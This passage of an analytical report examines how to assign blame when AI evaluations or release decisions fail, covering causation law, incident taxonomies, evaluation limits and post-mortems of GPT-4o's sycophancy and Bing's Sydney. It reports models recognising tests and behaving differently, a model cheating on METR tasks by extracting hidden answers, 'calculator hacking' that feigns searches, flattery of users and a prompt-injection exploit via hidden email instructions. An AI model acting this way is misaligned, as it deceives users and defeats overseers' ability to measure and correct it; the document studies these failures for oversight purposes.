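These 198 cases are overdetermined, meaning that either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm. The usual legal test of causation, the "but-for" test, asks whether the harm would have happened without the fault. Here it gives the absurd answer that neither failure caused the harm, because the chief executive would not have acted on a warning from a better evaluation, and a better chief executive would still have had no warning to act on.

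When the but-for test clears everyone, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, proposes that investigators ask first whether the fault was sufficient by itself, and then whether it formed any part, however small, of the full account of how the harm happened. He cites a court case in which 26 defendants had each discharged sewage into the water upstream of the plaintiff. No single discharge was large enough to do the damage, and probably none was needed for it, but all of them contributed. Wright does not count a fire that reaches a house after another has burned it down as a cause of the destruction, even though it would have destroyed the house if the first had never started.

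Failures to act are harder to sort than fires. The standard example is a 1928 Alabama case in which a company rented out a car with allegedly defective brakes and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to fellow lawyers, Wright (2025) corrects the usual account of the case, including his own. The court found too little evidence that the brakes were defective; it did not excuse the company on the ground that the driver would have hit the victim anyway. Wright argues that if the brakes were defective, the defect caused the accident and the driver's failure to brake did not, because "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

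On that view, the cause is the failure that happened first, which may not be the one at the earliest step. Suppose that Larkfield's evaluators ran their two-hour test and the chief executive, who would have ignored any warning, never got one. The weak test is then the cause. But suppose that, before any testing began, the chief executive had promised investors a launch date and told staff that nothing would move it. The promise is then the cause, like the defective brakes, and the weak test is like the driver who never pressed the pedal. Dated records could show which of these happened. The comparison with the brakes is imperfect because a chief executive can change their mind, so investigators should be slow to conclude that a decision could not have been changed.

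Wright contrasts the Alabama case with a 2025 verdict in Florida, where a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone, and Tesla had designed the car so that pressing the accelerator overrode the automatic braking. Wright thinks neither failure had already made the other irrelevant, since either an attentive driver or a car that stopped itself would have prevented the crash.

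For a company deciding what to repair, this contrast matters more than who caused the harm. Fixing one safeguard would have been enough if either could have prevented the harm. But when the hazard has to get through a test and then past a chief executive, Larkfield must fix both, because a court's finding that only one of them caused the harm does not improve the other.

When an evaluator misses a risk, investigators need evidence to conclude that decision-makers would have ignored a warning anyway. The chief executive's response to earlier results of the same kind would be enough, as would a written order to launch regardless of the test results. Without such evidence, the claim is speculation, and a careless evaluator would want an inquiry to believe it.

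### What existing schemes record

Investigators could use several existing schemes for classifying accidents to answer some of the five questions. Shappell and Wiegmann's system, usually known as HFACS, is the oldest discussed here. They built its first version from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. HFACS has four levels: the unsafe acts of the crew, the conditions that led to those acts, unsafe supervision, and influences from the wider organisation. The levels come from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up.

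The upper two levels suit Larkfield well. One category, failure to correct a known problem, covers supervisors who knowingly let a deficiency continue. Another covers how an organisation divides money between safety and keeping to schedule. But Shappell and Wiegmann provide no category for whether a test was valid. Pilots learn to trust their instruments over their eyes, which can mislead them in the dark, but this is good advice only if the instruments work. With frontier AI, the tests are the instruments, and whether they work is half of what an inquiry has to find out.

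*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It sorts causes into features of the system, such as its training data; features of the context, such as a malicious web page; and "cognitive errors", meaning visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts. The agent in effect takes the pilot's place, but no category covers supervisors, such as the people at the developer who ordered a test or approved a release. "Decision-making" in this scheme refers to the agent's choices, and a "decision error" in HFACS is usually a pilot's, so neither term means the same as decision failure.

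Ezell and colleagues' list of records to keep is more useful here than their categories. It includes activity logs, the exact model version, notes of what changed between versions, and the methods and results of evaluations. They illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Logs can also be deleted before anyone needs them. Anthropic's default at the time was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, with longer periods for some cases, so an inquiry that opens six weeks after an incident may be too late to answer the third question.

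Bajaj's scheme comes closest to covering the tests themselves. It has six classes of failure: drift in a model's behaviour, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Operational failures include "escalation breakdown", where an alert fires but reaches the wrong team or nobody. This is close to a reporting failure. No class covers an executive who receives a clear result and releases the model anyway.

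The scheme also has the least evidence for operational incidents, the class that an inquiry into decisions would need most. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, of which 36 were real and 14 were composites based on anonymised company experience. All six operational incidents were composites, because no purely operational incident was documented well enough in public. A second engineer agreed with Bajaj's labels on all 20 incidents in a sample, but the sample left out the operational class. In 19 of the 36 real cases, no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj acknowledges that public records such as lawsuits probably overstate the share of severe cases.

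Describing everything as a measurement can also hide a failure to check. One of Bajaj's main examples is a New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj treats the lawyer's review as a measurement that gave the same reading for real and invented cases. But the lawyer had not looked the cases up in a legal database, and skipping an available check is a different fault from using one that doesn't work.

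| Question | Shappell and Wiegmann | Ezell and colleagues | Bajaj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone ask? | Partly, under inadequate supervision and oversight | No | Partly, as a danger for which nobody set up an alert |
| Could a competent test have shown it? | No | No | Yes, incidental or structural blindness |
| Did the test show it? | No | No, but developers should keep evaluation records | Yes, evaluation failure |
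| Did the result reach the decider? | Partly, under communication within the organisation | No | Yes, escalation breakdown |
| Did the decider depart from a rule or the evidence? | Yes, supervisory violation or failure to correct a known problem | No | No |

Together, HFACS and Bajaj's scheme would cover most of what an inquiry into Larkfield needs. The gaps in each are not a serious fault, since both were designed to answer other questions. The same is true of *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong between agents and the people who use or encounter them. It warns that public incident repositories are uneven, and that the interaction itself is among the parts they record least consistently.

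Official forms do little to fill the gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for serious incidents includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to a later report. Larkfield could answer both questions truthfully by describing Heron's skill at hacking, without mentioning who approved the release.

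### Whether the line dissolves

The main objection to these criteria is that managers decide what evaluators can do. Larkfield's evaluators stopped Heron after two hours because they had three weeks and a fixed amount of computing time. The chief executive allowed three weeks because a competitor was about to launch. Perhaps the board had set a revenue target that left no room for a delay. If investigators keep asking why, every evaluator failure becomes a decision failure, so they have to choose where to stop.

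Accident researchers mostly agree with the premise. Shappell and Wiegmann write that even naming a "primary" cause is full of problems, and they trace crew errors back to budget cuts that reduced training. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture notes on a method of accident analysis, warns against "root cause seduction", in which belief in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control and they keep fixing symptoms while "having the same accident over and over". The notes add that accidents almost always combine operator error, flawed management decisions and flaws in physical design.

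The objection is strong as a point about blame. A finding of evaluator failure does not show that the evaluators deserve to lose their jobs, and a chief executive who gave them far too little time may deserve it more.

It is weaker as a point about repair. Suppose Larkfield doubles the evaluators' budget and changes nothing else. If the evaluators had wanted a day-long run all along, they use the money for one, and Heron reaches the pumps. If they believe two hours is enough, they run twice as many two-hour attempts, and Heron fails every time. The manager, the original budget and the original test are the same in both cases, but more money solves the problem only in the first. The second needs evaluators who understand why the length of a run matters. Larkfield can work out which remedy it needs by distinguishing the two kinds of failure. Ezell and colleagues similarly treat their own categories,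 which sometimes overlap, as a way to help people find corrective actions.

This reply doesn't work in every case. Evaluators who have had three requests for computing time refused may stop asking, and after a year or two they may sincerely believe that two hours is enough. They would then need both better training to recognize that the test is too short and more money to pay for a longer one, so the case should be classed as both an evaluator failure and a decision failure.

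A company can still stop tracing causes at a convenient point. Larkfield's chief executive will probably appoint the people who investigate Larkfield, and they will find it easier to criticise a test than their employer. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, people looking for a root cause usually settle on operator error or a technical fault and ignore management. A partial remedy is to require investigators who find an evaluator failure to ask who set the test's time, money and scope, what that person knew, and whether anyone had objected.

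They can stop when they reach a cause that the organisation cannot change. For Larkfield, this might be the competitor's launch date. A regulator looking at the same release could reasonably go a step further, because it can require every company to run the day-long test, so that no competitor gains by skipping it.

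## What experiments show about hazards that evaluations cannot see

Researchers can test whether a better evaluation would have shown a hazard by keeping the model fixed and changing only the evaluation. If a longer run or a more realistic prompt brings out behaviour that the first evaluation missed, a chief executive could not have found that behaviour by reading the first results more carefully.

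### Narrow coverage

A test can reveal behaviour only in situations that somebody thought to include. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests for extreme misconduct, such as blackmail, on its model Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the set consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios" and that the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests. Running such a set a thousand times would measure behaviour in those three scenarios precisely but give hardly any information about other situations. Anthropic's alignment researchers similarly worry that one model may fail less often than another partly because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

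GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI was not yet tracking this behavior, which its researchers call "calculator hacking". The deception is small, but a fixed list of tests would not have covered it.

### Unrepresentative prompts

Even a test that covers the right kind of misbehaviour may poorly predict what will happen after release if its prompts are too unlike ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem at OpenAI while testing an alternative in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

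Researchers took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each of 20 known kinds, from hateful content to lying about tool use, another model graded the replies, and the share it marked as bad became the forecast rate. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

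OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study that compared a simulation of deployment with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. According to the summary, the company uses these tests for system cards and launch decisions. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give.

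Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. All four models scored 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts for it, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is blindness in Bajaj's sense, since the score stayed the same while the behaviour changed. For help with violent crime, the score moved in the wrong direction between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Failures on the Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. However, thirteen cases is a small sample, and including the small changes narrows the gap to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27.

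Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than a cruder forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, it came closer in 8. A company most needs to get those categories right, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

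OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the simulation had reproduced the real environment faithfully, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

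The method also can't find rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The sample is also limited to what people already ask of existing models. Few people ask a chatbot to spend a day attacking a water utility, so Larkfield would learn almost nothing about Heron and the pumps by replaying old chats. OpenAI still recommends adversarial testing for such dangers.

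The audit for new misbehaviour has less evidence behind it than the forecasts. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. To conclude that no new kind was more common than about 3 in 100,000, they had to assume that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. Their evidence that it catches anything is calculator hacking, which they detected in a simulated release of GPT-5.1 after they knew about it. They write only that the audit "would have surfaced" the habit. OpenAI's summary repeats those words once but elsewhere says that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". An executive who read only the second version would trust the audit too much, even though the study itself was sound.

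### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also ask the right question but stop testing too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and let models submit answers repeatedly.

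On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points. Raising the limit added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of two software benchmarks. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a low score greatly understates a model's ability, but can't rule it out without running the test with a higher limit.

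Newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, where they solved harder problems. A limit that was generous for last year's model can therefore be too tight for a newer one, even if Larkfield changes nothing. Even the institute's own limits were sometimes too low. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens.

A problem counted as solved if any one of up to 999 submissions was right. This scoring was lenient, but it is reasonable when the concern is an attacker who needs to get in only once.

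Developers sometimes cause weak elicitation by limiting testers' access. Outside testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some of them now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model that refuses to answer can look much like one that doesn't know the answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should report separate results for the model with and without safeguards.

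They illustrated the point with four models that were current or recent at the time. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%. An evaluator would have needed both results to tell these three models apart, because o1 was similar to GPT-4o in knowledge and to Gemini in refusals. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. They describe their thresholds for concern as arbitrary.

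Having both results helps investigators find where a failure occurred. If the tests showed that Heron could reach the pumps before Larkfield added safeguards but not afterwards, the chief executive knew that safety depended on the safeguards, and investigators can start with how well anyone had tested them. If Larkfield recorded only the second result, nobody can tell whether the evaluators measured what Heron was able to do or only how it behaved with the safeguards in place.

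### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

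Models can recognize conventional evaluations even more easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it classified about 99–100% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, so their simulation method is a clear improvement on this point. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a conversation affects how real it looks, and that regenerating the last few replies does not remove the effect. This matters less to OpenAI, which replays conversations with its own models, than to an outside auditor who has to test another company's model on public ChatGPT logs.

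A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models also don't always mention what they notice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell tests from ordinary chats using the internal activity of six open models, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one. Some of that signal may reflect the format of exam questions rather than any suspicion of being tested.

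A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it acts on that recognition. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add harmless annotations to their code more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, and a gap of 7.0% between test and ordinary use remained. In a second, smaller model the gap was 65.3%. Because the behaviour was trained in deliberately, the experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning testing, but not how often this happens. Developers also monitor models' written reasoning for warning signs, which works only while that reasoning is legible and complete.

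*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is some evidence that recognising the test had made the model behave better, although suppressing a feature may also disturb a model in other ways.

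Making tests more realistic may not be enough to fix this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real life. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details were. Heron has never worked at a water utility, so being placed in one is already a clue that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. That evaluator did not fail in the sense used here, since a refusal to assess can't easily be mistaken for a clean result.

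### Tasks that the strongest models outgrow or game

METR (2026) had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model has an even chance of completing. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for ten hours.

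GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measurement then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
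|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Readers could not have corrected for these problems by studying the figures more closely.

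METR nevertheless concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the failed measurement adds little support for it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

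METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators know how likely their test is to catch misbehaviour.

Many frontier models now also score so high on routine hacking tests that the results barely distinguish them, Axios reports. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators know how to build that test but may not be able to afford it.

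### Testing again after the event

After Heron attacks a utility, investigators will learn more from rerunning Larkfield's old test if they also run it on a harmless model. If the two models keep getting the same score, the test could not tell them apart. If Heron now fails, the original evaluators may have run the test badly or been unlucky, or someone may have lost the result.

One rerun is not enough to tell these apart. Suppose Heron reaches the pumps in 5% of two-hour attempts. Twenty attempts would all fail about 36% of the time, so the evaluators could have followed a sound procedure and still missed the hazard. Two hundred attempts would produce about ten successes. The investigators would then know that the original test could reveal the hazard but was too small to do so reliably.

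The next step is to build the missing test and ask whether its method was available before the release. Calculator hacking is a minor hazard but a useful trial case. The retrospective audit of GPT-5.1 found the habit, so such a test can work. It is less clear whether the method was available in time. OpenAI already had the saved conversations, the new model and automated graders in November 2025, but its researchers didn't publish their early work on this kind of evaluation until December. It would be harsh to call the November testing incompetent for omitting the method, though the same omission a year later would be much harder to defend.

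Evaluators have less excuse for missing a hazard because of a token limit, since raising the limit takes money rather than a new method. An evaluator can fairly defend a published ranking of models by saying that everyone else used the same limit. That defence is weak for a claim that Heron cannot attack utilities, because the customary limit was never meant to support such a claim.

Retesting can show investigators that a test could not detect a hazard, but not whether the chief executive would have acted on the results of a better test or had refused to pay for one.

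### When the testers had said so

If the evaluators disclosed a weakness in their test, whoever relied on the result is responsible for that choice. Suppose Larkfield's evaluators wrote, "We stopped after two hours, and Heron was still making progress." If the chief executive read this and treated Heron as harmless, that was a decision failure, even though the test was weak.

Anyone at OpenAI who quoted 11.3 hours as GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability would be making a claim that METR declined to make in its report. OpenAI has put itself in a similar position with Challenging Prompts. Since June 2026 it has had published evidence that these tests did little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI could therefore hardly blame the tests if it relied on their scores alone and a later model produced far more extremist content than those scores implied.

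The disclosure has to be specific. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For Heron, that claim might be "did not reach the pumps within two hours, in a network it probably recognised as a mock-up". A chief executive can act on this by asking for a longer run. If every report from Larkfield's evaluators includes the same line about results being a lower bound, the chief executive will soon stop reading that line, and the evaluators can't fairly claim to have warned anyone about the pumps.

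## Post-mortems of released products: GPT-4o, Bing and Grok

Rerunning a test can show what it was able to detect, but only people inside the company know what staff noticed before a release and who overruled them. Companies rarely disclose this. OpenAI disclosed much of it in the spring of 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or encourage risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described no specific injury, so by its own account this was a near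 miss.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including ones for accuracy and safety. For the GPT-4o update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

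OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, the people who tried it seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had tested well, and it chose to launch.

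The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Where the GPT-4o failure lay

People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not require new versions to be tested for these problems before release. That is close to a failure to ask, although OpenAI did not disclose whether anyone had proposed such a test and been turned down.

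A competent test at the time could probably have detected the sycophancy. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that researchers had been publishing on sycophancy well before the update. OpenAI recognised the behaviour from early usage and feedback within two days of the full release, so it can't have been very subtle, though far more people were using the model by then than any test would involve. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations would have made testing harder, because it made sycophancy worse in some cases. A test on blank accounts would have missed that effect, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to invent enough user profiles to cover normal use.

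The A/B test may have been misleading. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests, and it had just trained the model partly on similar ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well because of that flattery. This is worse than blindness in Bajaj's sense, because the faulty model could score higher than a sound one.

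The decision-makers knew about the experts' unease, since OpenAI describes them weighing it. It is harder to judge whether launching anyway went against the evidence. OpenAI did not yet treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch. The strength of the warning depends on how often the same experts felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI did not report.

Some invented numbers show how much the experts' rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious personality fault, and that the experts feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance of a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, the chance is 64%. The good test scores should hardly have lowered either figure where sycophancy was concerned, because the tests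 could not detect it.

Whoever approved the launch did not knowingly accept the risk of sycophancy either, because they had weighed a vague discomfort about the model's tone that the experts had not attributed to sycophancy. The failure was therefore one of both evaluation and decision. OpenAI had not required a test for a hazard its staff knew about, and it then discounted the only signal that might have made up for the missing test.

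### The case for a single cause

Some commentators blame a single cause. Lambert argues that OpenAI launched the model because it "could not measure a signal". He estimates that the company had hundreds of indicators to check, almost all of them favourable, and notes that AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores. He also thinks OpenAI's training grew more complicated faster than the company expanded the evaluations to match. If he is right, the fault was a gap in the tests, and anyone looking at the same results might have launched the model.

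Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts' vibe checks. OpenAI's own description of the vibe checks supports him, because they were meant to catch issues that those tests might miss. They can't do that if good results in the tests are enough to dismiss what the experts find.

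Willison's argument better explains the launch decision, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had only the experts' impressions to rely on. With a sycophancy score, the decision-makers would not have needed to rely on those impressions. But OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, and it used them more to track progress than to block releases. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it could have recorded the problem and still released the update.

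Many people in Lambert's circles suspected that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only when the public objected. Lambert rejects this, reporting that people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about keeping users hooked. This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from people with a reason to give that answer, and it concerns the trainers more than the executives who approve releases. An internal explanation of why OpenAI added the ratings to its training would be better evidence, but the company did not publish one.

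### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to fix both its evaluations and the way it makes launch decisions. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Volunteers would try some new versions before everyone else. The company also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

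Outsiders can check the promise about evaluations fairly easily by looking for a sycophancy result in the system card. The promise about qualitative evidence is harder to check. The best proof would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because its experts objected, even though the metrics were good, but companies seldom announce products they didn't release. A smooth launch isn't proof either, because the experts may have had no doubts or may have been ignored.

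OpenAI's evaluations still had gaps after it made these promises. It had fixed its coverage of sycophancy, but when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, more than six months later, it was not yet tracking calculator hacking, which a test for sycophancy would not have caught. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its word, because it had warned in the post-mortem that its evaluations would not catch everything.

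### Bing in India

OpenAI completed its normal checks on GPT-4o, but several reports say that Microsoft skipped one in a 2022 trial, when it gave some Bing users in India an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft did not have approval from its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which was supposed to review powerful models before their first release, according to the reports. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4.

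Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covers an early account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said some staff thought Microsoft had not properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before adding it to Bing. Microsoft denied this. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal later gave a fuller account, which Windows Central summarises in *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. According to that summary, an independent member of OpenAI's board learned of the Indian trial from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended without mentioning it.

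In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told much the same story in The New Yorker. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes their account, in which the employee pulled the director, Tasha McCauley, aside to ask whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them that it was "kind of completely ignored".

These accounts rely on people who had fallen out with Altman, and the two investigations may share sources. Microsoft's change of position is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to invent an admission that contradicts its own spokesman. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that GPT-4 had not been involved, but the company later confirmed that it had tested the model on Bing in India.

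It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the trial and that nobody told its leadership about it at the time. These can both be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, but then Altman may have been silent at the meeting because he didn't know. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, treats the episode as one of several failures to inform the board. It also says that in winter 2022 Altman told directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned the body had approved only one.

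If the reports are right, Microsoft made a decision failure. A rule required a review, and somebody with the power to start the trial started it without one. It was also a failure to ask, because nobody asked the questions that the safety board existed to ask. At OpenAI there was a reporting failure, since employees knew about the breach but the directors did not.

Users gave Microsoft a separate warning. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a November 2022 complaint from India about a hostile Bing chatbot called Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. Semafor found the complaint on Microsoft's support forum, where another user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to understand what the users meant and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

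In February 2023, Microsoft launched its new Bing in the United States, and the chatbot was soon insulting and threatening people. A user in an earlier trial in India had described the same behaviour on a forum more than two months before the launch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such faults were "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the trial in India took place outside the lab. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing business, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. By his account, the forum posts never reached him, which would make this a reporting failure.

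Semafor excused executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thought they should have known that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it took a bot off Twitter within a day for posting racist abuse. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft not to launch the Bing chatbot too early, according to Lokmat Times's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. If that warning reached the people who set the launch date, part of the fault lies in their decision rather than in how risks were reported to them.

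The link between the skipped review and Sydney's behaviour is weak. The user who complained in November may have been talking to an older model, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India since late 2020. The safety board might also have missed the hostility, which tended to appear in long, odd conversations. The missing approval shows that Microsoft could get around the rule, but not that following it would have prevented the hostile replies.

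### Grok's image editing

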